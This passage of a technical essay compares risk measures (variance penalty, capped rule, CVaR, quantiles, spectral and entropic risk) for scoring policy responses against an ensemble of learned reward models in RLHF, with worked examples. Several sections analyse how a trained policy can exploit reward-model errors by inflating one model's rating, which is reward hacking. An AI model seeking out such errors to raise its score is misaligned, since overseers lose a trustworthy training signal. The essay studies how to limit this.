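With B, the adversary gives Models 1 to 4 a probability of 0.4 each and Model 5 a probability of −0.6. The expected reward under these weights is −1 and the cost is 2, so the score is 1. But a probability of −0.6 corresponds to nothing in the ensemble. If we require the probabilities to be non-negative, the adversary's best choice is to give Model 5 zero and the others 0.25 each. The expected reward is then 2 and the cost is 0.125, which gives the capped score of 2.125. With C, the adversary puts all the probability on Model 5, for an expected reward of −1 and a cost of 2. None of these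 probabilities is negative, so the cap doesn't change C's score.

However, the capped rule ignores any increase in Model 5's rating above 3.25, so it can't distinguish B from a response rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and 100. Wang and Chen (2024) address this with a strictly monotone version, in which each model must retain at least a fraction ζ of its original probability, with ζ between 0 and 1. The adversary therefore can't remove a model completely, and an extra point from any model raises the score by at least ζ/n.

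With the floor, the strict score equals ζ times the plain mean plus (1 − ζ) times a capped score that uses the larger penalty weight λ/(1 − ζ). The table compares the three rules as Model 5's rating of B varies, with λ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.2.

| Model 5's rating | Variance penalty | Capped rule | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.25 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 2.13 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 2.125 | 2.18 |
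| 7 | 1 | 2.125 | 2.28 |
| 12 | −4 | 2.125 | 2.48 |

The strict version is an obvious improvement for an investor, because a larger prize is worth having, but less clearly one for an agent with learned rewards. A policy that can push one model's rating up without limit can also push the strict score up without limit, although at ζ = 0.2 each extra point of rating raises the strict score by only 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the plain mean.

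### Equal variances, unequal dangers

The variance penalty has another weakness that monotonicity does not cover. B and C both score 1, but C is more dangerous. If one of the five models is right and we do not know which, B is worth at least 2, while C has a one-in-five chance of being worth −1. Squaring the deviations discards their direction, so B and C get the same score for every λ.

The mean and variance together say surprisingly little about the worst outcomes. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, reviews a known formula for how bad they can be. In terms of rewards, if we know only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, CVaR at level α can be as low as

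μ − σ√((1 − α)/α).

If the worst α fraction of outcomes averages μ − d, the rest must average μ + dα/(1 − α) to keep the overall mean at μ. The difference between these two group averages contributes d²α/(1 − α) to the variance. This can't exceed the total variance σ², so d is at most σ√((1 − α)/α).

| Worst fraction α | Lowest possible CVaR | CVaR of a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | μ − 2σ | μ − 1.40σ |
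| 10% | μ − 3σ | μ − 1.755σ |
| 5% | μ − 4.36σ | μ − 2.06σ |
| 1% | μ − 9.95σ | μ − 2.67σ |

The gap widens as the outcomes become rarer. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the worst 5% of outcomes would average −1.13 under a normal distribution but could average as low as −5.72 under other distributions. At α = 20%, C has the lowest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation, 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, while B's CVaR is 2.

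Li extends the formula from CVaR to all coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. For each measure, the worst value consistent with a known mean and variance is the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. This justifies the standard-deviation penalty for an agent that knows only the mean and variance of the reward. An agent with an ensemble also knows what each model predicts. Subtracting 4.36 standard deviations gives B a score of −5.72 because the formula allows for outcomes that none of the five models predicts.

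Neither response second-order dominates the other, so whether B is better than C depends partly on the agent's utility function. An agent that gains nothing from rewards above 4 would prefer C, which gives it an average utility of 3, compared with 2.4 for B. B is better for any agent whose utility rises with reward, has diminishing returns, and bends less sharply as rewards increase (formally, has a positive third derivative). Exponential utility has these properties. Such an agent accepts a chance of a large gain more readily than a chance of an equally large loss.

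A natural remedy is semivariance, which averages the squared deviations below the mean and counts those above it as zero. B's semivariance is 0.8 and C's is 3.2. For symmetric ratings, the semivariance is half the variance, so we double the penalty weight to 1 for a fair comparison. B then scores 2.2, A scores 2 and C scores −0.2.

Semivariance separates good surprises from bad ones, but it does not fully restore monotonicity. Raising one high rating also raises the mean, which leaves the other ratings further below it. The score starts to drop once the average shortfall below the mean exceeds 1/(2λ). In our example, B's score starts to drop when Model 5's rating passes 5.125, and it falls below 2 when the rating passes 8.25. If Model 5 rated B at 12, B's score would be 0.8, still lower than A's.

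One way to avoid this problem is to penalize the square root of the semivariance, called the semideviation, which is the kind of measure that Ogryczak and Ruszczynski study. Raising one model's rating by a small amount raises the mean by 1/n of that amount, and the semideviation can't rise by more than the mean does. The mean minus c semideviations is therefore monotone whenever c is at most 1, for an ensemble of any size. At c = 1, B scores 2.11, A scores 2 and C scores 1.21. The ordinary standard deviation offers no comparable guarantee, because its limit on c shrinks as the ensemble grows.

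Another option is to measure shortfalls from a fixed target instead of the mean. Raising a rating then leaves all the other shortfalls unchanged, so it can only improve the overall score. But someone must choose the target, and learned rewards have no fixed zero point. Engineers would first have to give the models a common one, for example by expressing each rating relative to that model's average for the reference policy.

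### Is a very high rating good news?

These criticisms come from finance, where a payoff of 7 is money the investor receives. A rating of 7 from one reward model is only an estimate, and training a policy against the ensemble tends to find responses where such estimates are wrong. Hahami and colleagues explain the variance penalty's appeal this way, and on this view the penalty is meant to give B a low score.

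The reply is reasonable, but discounting Model 5 is not enough to put B below A. If Model 5 is wrong and the other four are right, B is worth 2, the same as A. B's median rating, its lowest rating and its average without Model 5 are all 2. B deserves a lower score than A only if Model 5's high rating is evidence that the other four ratings are also too high.

We can work out how strong that evidence has to be. Let s be the probability that Model 5 is right about B, and let h be B's average true reward if Model 5 is wrong. B's expected reward is 7s + (1 − s)h, which is below 2 only if

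h < (2 − 7s)/(1 − s).

If Model 5 has no chance of being right, h must be below 2. If it has a 20% chance, h must be below 0.75, and for a score of 1 to be correct for B, h must be −0.5. A cautious agent might reject B at somewhat higher values of h, but in each case the true reward must be able to fall below all of the ensemble's predictions.

Ensemble members often train on the same comparisons and start from the same language model, so they may share a flaw. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensemble members can fail in the same ways. Suppose all five models overrate confident but unsupported statements, Model 5 most of all. Its unusual rating of B would suggest that the other ratings are inflated too. Disagreement may also indicate that a response is unlike anything in the training data, where all five ratings are guesses. Because the policy is trained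 to get high scores, the unfamiliar responses it finds are more likely to be overrated than those it would produce at random.

The case fails if errors are independent, or if Model 5 is the only one that has learned to recognise something valuable. The variance penalty would then do harm, because each point removed from Model 5's rating raises B's score by about 0.6, more than the 0.4 gained by adding a point to any other model's rating. Training would teach the policy to avoid the quality that Model 5 had correctly learned to reward.

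Preventing exploitation does not require such a strong incentive. Under the capped rule, starting from a response that all n models rate equally, the most a policy can gain by inflating one model's rating is

1/(4λ(n − 1)).

With five models and λ = 0.5, that is 0.125, however large the error. Training on the capped score gives the policy almost no reward for finding Model 5's mistakes, and it doesn't favor A over B either. Unlike the cap, the variance penalty also drives the policy away from responses that one model rates highly, which helps only if those responses are worse than the other models' scores indicate.

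The reply also doesn't explain why B and C should tie. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of a serious error in either direction. C's ratings could come from one model rating it too low or four rating it too high. If both true values were equally likely beforehand, the single error would be 9³, or 729, times as likely as the four errors. The best estimates would then be 4 for C and 2 for B, so C would be the best of the three responses.

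The models may instead share errors. Hahami and colleagues illustrate their argument with a suspect response that eight of ten models rate highly and two rate as bad, and C has the same proportions of high and low ratings. If the policy has found a flaw that leads most of the ensemble to overrate C, the one low rating may be the only accurate one, which would make C the worst choice. The variance penalty gives C the same score as B in either case, even though independent errors are a reason to prefer C and shared errors are a strong reason to avoid it.

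Hahami and colleagues object to scores below the ensemble's lowest rating, because no probability distribution over the models' ratings could produce them. The variance penalty gives B such a score whenever λ exceeds 0.25, but C only when λ exceeds 1. The response with one unusually good rating therefore falls below its lowest rating at a smaller λ than the response with one unusually bad rating.

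An engineer who believes that high outliers signal hidden faults can test this by pairing responses rated like B with responses rated like A and asking people which they prefer. If rewards follow the Bradley–Terry scale, scores of 1 for B and 2 for A imply that annotators would choose B about 27% of the time. If they choose it half the time or more, the variance penalty is rejecting responses that people like at least as well.

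## Coherent risk measures, CVaR and quantiles

The capped rule repairs one defect of one score. A more general approach is to list the properties any sensible score should have and check which scores have them. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four such properties in *Coherent Measures of Risk* and called a risk measure "coherent" if it has all four. They used these properties to examine existing rules, including those of American securities regulators.

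### The four axioms

In this theory, the risk of a financial position is the amount of cash its holder must add to make it acceptable, for example to a supervisor. Reversing the sign gives a score for which higher is better. Let X be an uncertain reward, S(X) its score, and a "case" one possible state of the world. For an ensemble, each case is one of the models being right, so X is a list of ratings. The axioms for rewards are:

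- **Monotonicity:** if X is at least as high as Y in every case, then S(X) ≥ S(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** S(X + c) = S(X) + c for any fixed number c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** S(bX) = b · S(X) for any b ≥ 0.
- **Superadditivity:** S(X + Y) ≥ S(X) + S(Y).

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for the same axioms in robotics. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do, and ask what a sensible deposit would look like. They assume that all costs are in money, since otherwise the deposit has no clear meaning. A learned reward does not fit that assumption, because nobody can deposit it and its zero point is arbitrary. Applying the axioms to learned rewards therefore requires a reason for each one that does not depend on money.

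### Whether the reasons survive without money

**Monotonicity** is the easiest axiom to carry over from finance to reward uncertainty. A position that pays at least as much as another in every case can't need more capital, and this argument requires only that more is better. Applying it to rewards assumes that the ensemble's ratings are the possible values of the true reward. Someone who thinks Model 5's high rating of B is a sign that the other four ratings are inflated rejects that assumption. Because they disagree about which rewards are possible, they should lower the ratings or add a case in which B is bad. Other people can then check the suspicion against evidence more easily than if it were hidden in the scoring formula.

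In finance, **translation invariance** means that adding 10 in cash to a position reduces the capital it needs by 10. The property matters for learned rewards because comparisons between responses do not determine the reward's zero point. If we add 10 to every rating, a translation-invariant score rises by 10 for every response, so the ranking stays the same.

However, the axiom covers only adding the same constant to every model's ratings, and each reward model can have its own zero point. If we add 5 to all of Model 5's ratings, its comparisons between responses do not change, but C's five ratings all become 4, while the lowest ratings of A and B are still 2. C's worst-case score rises from −1, the lowest of the three, to 4, the highest.

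Every cautious score has this problem. Suppose a monotone, translation-invariant score S ranks responses the same way whatever constants the models add. A response with the list of rewards X, one from each model, ties with a response that every model scores at S(X). The tie must persist when we add the same list of constants Z to both, so S(X + Z) = S(X) + S(Z). Only a weighted average with fixed weights can satisfy this for every X and Z. The models must share a zero point before we can use any other score.

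**Positive homogeneity** is the most disputed of the four axioms in finance. It implies that an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) calls this "questionable from a financial point of view". For instance, a very large holding may be difficult to sell.

The axiom has a better justification for learned rewards. Multiplying every reward by b usually just changes the units, as Majumdar and Pavone also suggest, and a change of units should not affect which response is best. Under a variance penalty it can, since dividing our fifteen ratings by four reversed the ranking. An engineer who doubles all the rewards can get the same policy by doubling the KL coefficient β if the score is homogeneous, but must also halve λ if the score uses a variance penalty.

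The unit of a learned reward has some meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, where a gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they gain. For example, people may agree almost unanimously that one of two harmless answers is better written. The drawback of homogeneity is that it prevents an agent from becoming more cautious as the real stakes rise. That kind of caution requires a reward scale on which the size of a gap reflects the size of a benefit or harm, and comparisons alone do not supply one.

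**Superadditivity** expresses the value of diversification. Two positions held together should not need more capital than they would separately, because a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Suppose a policy answers one prompt with a response rated like B and another with a response rated like C. Each reward is uncertain, but the total is 6 under every model, since 2 + 4 and 7 − 1 are both 6.

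Whether this offset is real depends on what the rewards represent. Money from one investment can cover the losses of another, but an excellent answer to one user does nothing for another user who received a harmful one. The usual RLHF objective averages reward over prompts, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted that kind of trade, and anyone who rejects the trade should object to adding the rewards at all. Majumdar and Pavone raise a related doubt using the example of a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright while looking at a target. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what scoring them separately would mean.

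Superadditivity is also useful for a reason that doesn't depend on one user's gain offsetting another's loss. If an engineer scores the parts of a job separately, the sum of those scores is never higher than the score of the whole job. Without superadditivity, every part can pass even when the whole job would fail.

Föllmer and Weber prefer a weaker requirement, which replaces both homogeneity and superadditivity:

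S(pX + (1 − p)Y) ≥ p · S(X) + (1 − p) · S(Y), for any p between 0 and 1.

This property, called concavity for rewards and convexity for losses, means that a blend of two options never scores worse than the same blend of their scores. Every coherent score has it, and so do some scores that are not homogeneous, including the capped rule and entropic risk.

Economists reach the same condition by considering agents who are averse to uncertainty. Föllmer and Weber describe a choice between two bets, one that wins in the first of two scenarios and one that wins in the second, when nobody knows how likely either scenario is. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets gives a 50% chance of winning whichever scenario occurs, so such an agent may prefer the toss to either bet. Similarly, a policy that returns B half the time and C half the time has an expected reward of 3 under every model, which gives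 a cautious agent a reason to prefer it to B or C. Buridan's axiom rules out this preference.

### Coherent scores as worst cases over beliefs

The four axioms are equivalent to a single formula. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, state it for rewards. A score is coherent exactly when there is a set Q of probability assignments such that

S(X) = the minimum of Σ qᵢrᵢ over all q in Q.

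Each q in the set Q is a probability distribution over the models, representing a possible belief about which one is right. The score is the lowest expected reward under any q in Q. This way of writing the score is called the dual representation, and Q is called the risk envelope.

Any score of this form is coherent. Raising a rating can't lower any of the expected rewards, so it can't lower their minimum. Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number, does the same to every expected reward and so to their minimum. The score is superadditive because the belief that is worst for X + Y gives X an expected reward of at least S(X) and Y at least S(Y). Proving the converse, that every coherent score has such a set of beliefs, requires a theorem from convex analysis.

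The formula also limits the score. An average of ratings can't be lower than the lowest rating, so no coherent score falls below the worst case. The variance penalty breaks this limit when it gives B a score of 1. If a coherent score treats all the models alike, it also never exceeds the plain mean of their ratings.

The mean and the worst-case score are the two extremes among coherent risk measures. For the mean, Q contains only the original belief that all models are equally likely to be right. For the worst-case score, Q contains every possible belief, including certainty that the lowest-rating model is right. Both measures satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine how cautious an agent should be. Under the mean, B and C tie at 3, ahead of A. Under the worst-case score, A and B tie at 2 and C scores −1. Majumdar and Pavone regard both extremes as often unsuitable, because a passenger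 would not be reassured that a self-driving car avoids crashing on average, and a car that must never crash would have to stay parked.

A penalty on the standard deviation can also be coherent. The mean minus k standard deviations is the lowest expected reward over all beliefs whose chi-squared divergence from the original belief is at most k². If k is large, some of those "beliefs" contain negative probabilities and monotonicity fails. If k is at most 1/√(n − 1), the limit we found earlier, none of them do and the score is coherent.

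Engineers can also choose the set of beliefs directly. Suppose Models 1 to 4 are equally credible, but estimates of the chance that Model 5 is right range from 10% to 40%. The worst belief for B is 10%, which gives 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. The worst belief for C is 40%, which gives 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 2. A scores 2 under any belief. This worst-case score is coherent even though it treats Model 5 differently from the rest, which may be appropriate if Model 5 was trained on different data. Föllmer and Weber see this flexibility as a strength of the theory, because it allows for situations where nobody can defend a single set of probabilities.

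The wider family of concave scores has a similar formula, in which every belief is allowed but each carries a charge:

S(X) = the minimum of Σ qᵢrᵢ + penalty(q).

A coherent score is the special case where the penalty is either zero or infinite. The capped rule uses the chi-squared divergence as its penalty, and entropic risk uses the KL divergence.

### Lower quantiles

The lower quantile at level α is the largest number x such that the reward falls below x with probability at most α. In finance, its negative is called "value at risk". Banks used it for many years to set their reserves, partly because it is easy to understand as a loss they should expect to exceed only rarely.

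For an ensemble, a quantile works like a voting rule. With five equally credible models and α = 0.3, the 30% quantile is the highest value x such that at least four models predict a reward of x or more for the response. One model may predict less than x because it carries only 20% of the weight, while two would carry 40% and exceed α. The quantile is 2 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so the agent chooses C.

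C's score doesn't depend on how low Model 5's rating is. If Model 5 rated C at −1,000 instead of −1, the 30% quantile would still be 4. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, restated here in terms of rewards. One option pays −1, −2 or −3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another pays −1, −1.99 or −10 billion with the same probabilities. The 30% quantiles are −2 and −1.99, so the rule ranks the second option higher despite its 20% chance of disaster.

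Ignoring a low rating is sometimes correct, as it is for C when the models' errors are rare and independent. Quantiles also suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as a collision, where it makes sense to limit the probability and there is no severity to measure. They are a poor choice when the one low rating may be the only one that reflects a real problem, or when severity matters as much as probability.

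Quantiles satisfy the first three axioms but not superadditivity. Take two independent rewards, each equal to −10 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise. They might be the rewards for two unrelated prompts, each with a small chance of a serious failure. The probability that one of them falls below 0 is only 4%, so each has a 5% quantile of 0. The probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

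so the 5% quantile of the sum is −10. The two scores add up to 0, but the score of the total is −10.

The discrepancy grows with the number of prompts. With 100 such prompts, the 5% quantiles still add up to 0, but the total has a 5% quantile of −70 and there is a 98% chance of at least one failure. An engineer who checks only the quantile of each response would miss this risk.

Brown and colleagues list three objections to using quantiles for uncertain reward functions. A quantile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are, it isn't coherent, and finding the policy with the highest quantile is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Finding that policy is hard because quantiles are not concave, so a search that improves a policy in small steps can stop at an inferior one.

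### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. Unlike the α-quantile, which only marks where those outcomes begin, CVaR also reflects how bad they are. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Majumdar and Pavone cite this change as a sign of the axioms' influence.

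For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected reward given that the reward is at or below its α quantile. With a finite list of ratings, this definition can include too many of them. The 40% quantile of C is 4, and all five of C's ratings are at or below 4, so the definition gives their plain mean, 3. The worst 40% should contain only two of the five models, whose ratings of −1 and 4 average 1.5.

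Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to such cases, which are common wherever people work with samples or scenarios. Their formula, written for rewards, is

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[(z − X)⁺] },

where (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall below z, as in the capped rule.

We can think of z as a target for the reward. The objective is the target minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below it. Raising the target slightly increases the first term by the amount of the raise, and increases the subtracted term by that amount times the probability that the reward is below z, divided by α. The objective therefore increases until that probability reaches α, so the best target is the α quantile.

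At α = 0.4 the charge is 2.5 per unit of expected shortfall. The calculation for our three responses is as follows.

- For A, a target of 2 has no shortfall and gives a value of 2. With a higher target, all five models fall short, and each extra point of target costs 2.5 and earns 1. The score is 2.
- For B, a target of 2 again gives 2. With a target between 2 and 7, four of the five models fall short, so the value is z − 2.5 × 0.8 × (z − 2) = 4 − z, which is lower. The score is 2.
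- For C, a target between −1 and 4 leaves only Model 5 short, so the value is z − 2.5 × 0.2 × (z + 1) = 0.5z − 0.5. This rises until z reaches 4, where it equals 1.5. Above 4, all the models fall short and the value drops. The score is 1.5.

The dual representation gives the same results. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the risk envelope for CVaR contains every belief that multiplies each original probability by at most 1/α. With five equally likely models and α = 0.4, no model can have a probability above 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The worst allowed belief for C gives 0.5 to Model 5 and the remaining 0.5 to the others combined, so C's expected reward is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5.

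When α is at most 1/n, the cap on each model's probability is 1 or more, so a belief can put all its probability on one model and CVaR equals the worst-case score. With five models this happens at any α up to 0.2, so an engineer who asks for the worst 5% or 10% gets the worst-case score. At α = 0.05, CVaR averages over more than one model only if the ensemble has more than 20, and even then the estimate may be noisy.

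CVaR also handles the two independent rewards correctly. The worst 5% of outcomes for one of them consists of the 4% in which it is −10 and another 1% in which it is 0, so its CVaR is 0.8 × (−10) = −8. For the sum, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both fail and 4.84% in which one fails:

(0.0016 × (−20) + 0.0484 × (−10)) / 0.05 = −10.32.

This is higher than −8 − 8 = −16, as superadditivity requires.

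With 100 independent prompts, the separate CVaRs add up to −800, while the CVaR of the total is about −85, so scoring each response separately is far too pessimistic. But suppose one flaw in the reward model affects all 100 prompts, so that the responses either all fail or none do. The total is then −1,000 with a probability of 4%, and its CVaR is exactly −800, the same as the sum of the separate CVaRs. Majumdar and Pavone make this equality an axiom, called comonotone additivity: if two rewards always rise and fall together, combining them brings no benefit, so their scores should add. Quantiles also meet this axiom, but that is no advantage here, because the 5% quantile of the total is 0 despite the 4% chance of −1,000.

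The choice of α can change the ranking of B and C.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When αn isn't a whole number, CVaR counts part of a model. At α = 0.3 it covers one and a half models, so C's score is (−1 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 0.67.

B scores higher than C when α is below 0.5, and C scores higher when α is between 0.5 and 1. According to a result that Föllmer and Weber present, one reward second-order dominates another exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every α. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so their CVaRs must cross. B dominates A, so B's CVaR is at least as high as A's at every α.

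Many papers on language models apply CVaR to the spread of outcomes under a fixed reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF in which a single reward model scores many sampled responses and training raises the average score of the worst α fraction. This makes bad responses rarer if the reward model is right, but doesn't protect against errors in it. Brown and colleagues instead average a policy's return over the reward functions under which it does worst.

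### Giving the upside some weight

CVaR at α = 0.4 gives A and B the same score, although no model rates B lower than A and Model 5 rates it much higher. The tie is consistent with monotonicity, which requires only that B score at least as high as A. But the agent may then choose A, which would give up a lot of reward if Model 5 is right.

The tie occurs because CVaR ignores everything above the worst 40%. This helps when a policy is searching for errors in the models' ratings. If all five models rate a response equally, the policy must inflate at least four of the ratings to raise CVaR at α = 0.4. But CVaR is more sensitive than the mean to a rating of such a response that is too low. If one model wrongly lowers its rating by a point, CVaR falls by 0.5, while the mean falls by only 0.2.

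Brown and colleagues break ties of this kind by mixing CVaR with the mean. They warn that attending only to bad outcomes can produce absurdly cautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. With a share w on the mean, the score is

w · mean + (1 − w) · CVaR_α.

At w = 0.2 and α = 0.4, A scores 2, B scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and C scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8. B scores higher than C for any w below 1, and C scores higher than A when w exceeds one third. The mixture is coherent because a weighted average of coherent scores is always coherent.

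The mixture adds a floor to the cap on each model's probability. At these settings, each probability must lie between 0.04 and 0.44, so the agent never completely disregards a model. The floor works as it does in the strict version of the capped rule, and each extra point on the highest rating again adds 0.04 to the score.

Mixtures of this kind belong to a larger family called spectral risk measures, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*. To compute one for an ensemble, sort a response's ratings from lowest to highest, multiply them by a fixed list of weights and add up the results. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from one rating to the next, so that a worse rating always counts at least as much as a better one. These are the weights that several rules give to five sorted ratings:

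| Score | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% mean, 80% CVaR at 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected lowest of three draws | 0.488 | 0.296 | 0.152 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 30% quantile | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quantile is the only rule in the table that isn't spectral, because it gives all the weight to the second-lowest rating and none to the lowest. A spectral measure never gives a higher rating more weight than a lower one.

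Föllmer and Weber discuss the "expected lowest of three draws" as an example, in terms of losses. The score is the lowest rating from three models picked at random, with repeats allowed, averaged over all possible picks. A scores 2, B 2.04 and C 1.56. B is again ahead of A, but an extra point from Model 5 now adds only 0.008 to B's score. Drawing more models makes the score more cautious, and drawing only one gives the mean.

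Spectral measures are exactly the coherent scores that are also comonotone additive and law invariant. A law-invariant score depends only on the distribution of ratings. This is reasonable for an ensemble of interchangeable models, but it would prevent an engineer from treating Model 5 as a special case. Majumdar and Pavone recommend spectral measures for robots. They also recall a theorem that every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, the expected lowest of three draws puts a weight of 0.192 on CVaR at 0.2, which is the worst case for five models, and only 0.04 on the mean.

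Developers can choose the weights to suit how cautious a system needs to be. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, suggest that a medical system might need almost no tolerance for harmful outputs, while a general assistant could accept more risk to be more helpful. They apply spectral measures to the harm scores that one cost model gives a policy's responses, so their weights control how often the policy produces bad responses and do not address disagreement about what counts as bad.

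### Criteria against axioms

Scores that lack homogeneity usually fail superadditivity too, as adding a reward to a copy of itself shows. Two copies of B have ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 16. At λ = 0.5, the variance penalty gives them a combined score of −2, while their separate scores add up to 2. Entropic risk and the capped rule also fail superadditivity, because all three become more cautious as the spread grows. All three still satisfy concavity, so they never penalise blending.

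The variance penalty satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to a reward raises its mean by that constant and leaves its variance unchanged. This is the one place where the table below differs from Majumdar and Pavone's comparison, which lists the penalty as violating the axiom.

| Criterion | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity | Concavity |
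|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst-case score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR mixed with the mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus c semideviations, c at most 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | only if k ≤ 1/√(n − 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
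| Lower quantile | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Capped variance penalty | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | no | yes |

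## Entropic risk and its link to the variance penalty

Entropic risk is not coherent, but it matters here because the variance penalty is an approximation to it. Its score is

S = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where E averages over the models. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) used this measure in reinforcement learning for uncertainty about the environment before Hahami and colleagues applied it to learned rewards.

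### An adversary who pays to change beliefs

As with the capped rule, an adversary lowers the expected reward by changing each model's probability from 1/n to qᵢ. The cost is now τ for each unit of KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old, and the score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over q of { Σ qᵢrᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ) }.

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one model to another can't lower the total any further. This means that rᵢ + τ log(nqᵢ) has the same value for every model. Call that value S. Then

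nqᵢ = exp((S − rᵢ)/τ).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the average of nqᵢ across the models is 1. Averaging the right-hand side therefore gives exp(S/τ) · E[exp(−r/τ)] = 1, and solving for S gives the entropic formula. The adversary's total is the average of rᵢ + τ log(nqᵢ) weighted by the qᵢ, and each of those terms equals S, so the total is also S.

At τ = 1, when one model rates an action lower than another does, the adversary multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 for each point of difference. For B, the adversary cuts Model 5's probability from 0.2 to 0.002. The expected reward falls to 2.01, and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds 0.21, so B scores 2.22. For C, the adversary raises Model 5's probability to 0.97. The expected reward falls to −0.87 and the penalty adds 1.45, so C scores 0.58. A's expected reward is 2 under any beliefs, so the adversary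 leaves the probabilities unchanged and A scores 2.

The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives scores of 2, 1 and 1. Compared with entropic risk, it penalizes B too much and C too little. The variance penalty's adversary could assign Model 5 a negative probability, which is why a higher rating from that model lowered B's score. Entropic risk uses a KL cost, which makes every probability qᵢ an exponential and therefore positive. Because qᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with model i's rating, raising a rating always raises the score.

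### Between the mean and the worst case

When τ is very large, the penalty for moving the probabilities keeps the adversary from changing them much, and the score approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, this penalty almost disappears. The adversary then puts all the probability on the models with the lowest rating, and the score approaches the worst case. The table compares entropic risk with the variance penalty at λ = 1/(2τ).

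| τ | λ | Entropic risk, B | Entropic risk, C | Variance penalty, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.41 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.11 | −0.20 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.02 | −0.84 | −17 |

The two rules nearly agree at τ = 10, where neither penalises much. At τ = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below anything the models predict, while entropic risk stays close to the lowest rating.

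The score is never more than τ log n above the worst case, where n is the number of models in the ensemble, because the adversary can always put all the probability on the lowest-rating model for a penalty of τ log n. With five models and τ = 1, that limit is 1.61 points, so C could not score above 0.61 even if the other four models rated it 1,000. Letting one model limit the score this way helps if the other four share a flaw, but does harm if the models' errors are independent.

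A single high rating has much less influence. The adversary incurs a penalty of τ log(n/(n − 1)), or 0.22 in our example, for excluding one model, so B can't score above 2.23 however high Model 5's rating is. A policy that inflates one model's rating therefore gains little, though slightly more than the 0.125 available under the capped rule at λ = 0.5.

### What the variance penalty leaves out

The adversary's calculation shows why the two rules agree for a normally distributed reward. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(−r/τ) gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean lower by σ²/τ. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so the adversary pays σ²/(2τ). The score is

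μ − σ²/τ + σ²/(2τ) = μ − σ²/(2τ).

For other distributions, this is only the beginning of a series:

S = μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − κ₄/(24τ³) + …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and κ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviation minus 3σ⁴. The third term is the first that distinguishes B from C, because κ₃ is 12 for B and −12 for C. Adding this term to the variance penalty seems a natural way to repair it. At τ = 1, the results are as follows.

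| Terms included | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 1 | 1 |
| Up to the third | 3 | −1 |
| Up to the fourth | 2.83 | −1.17 |
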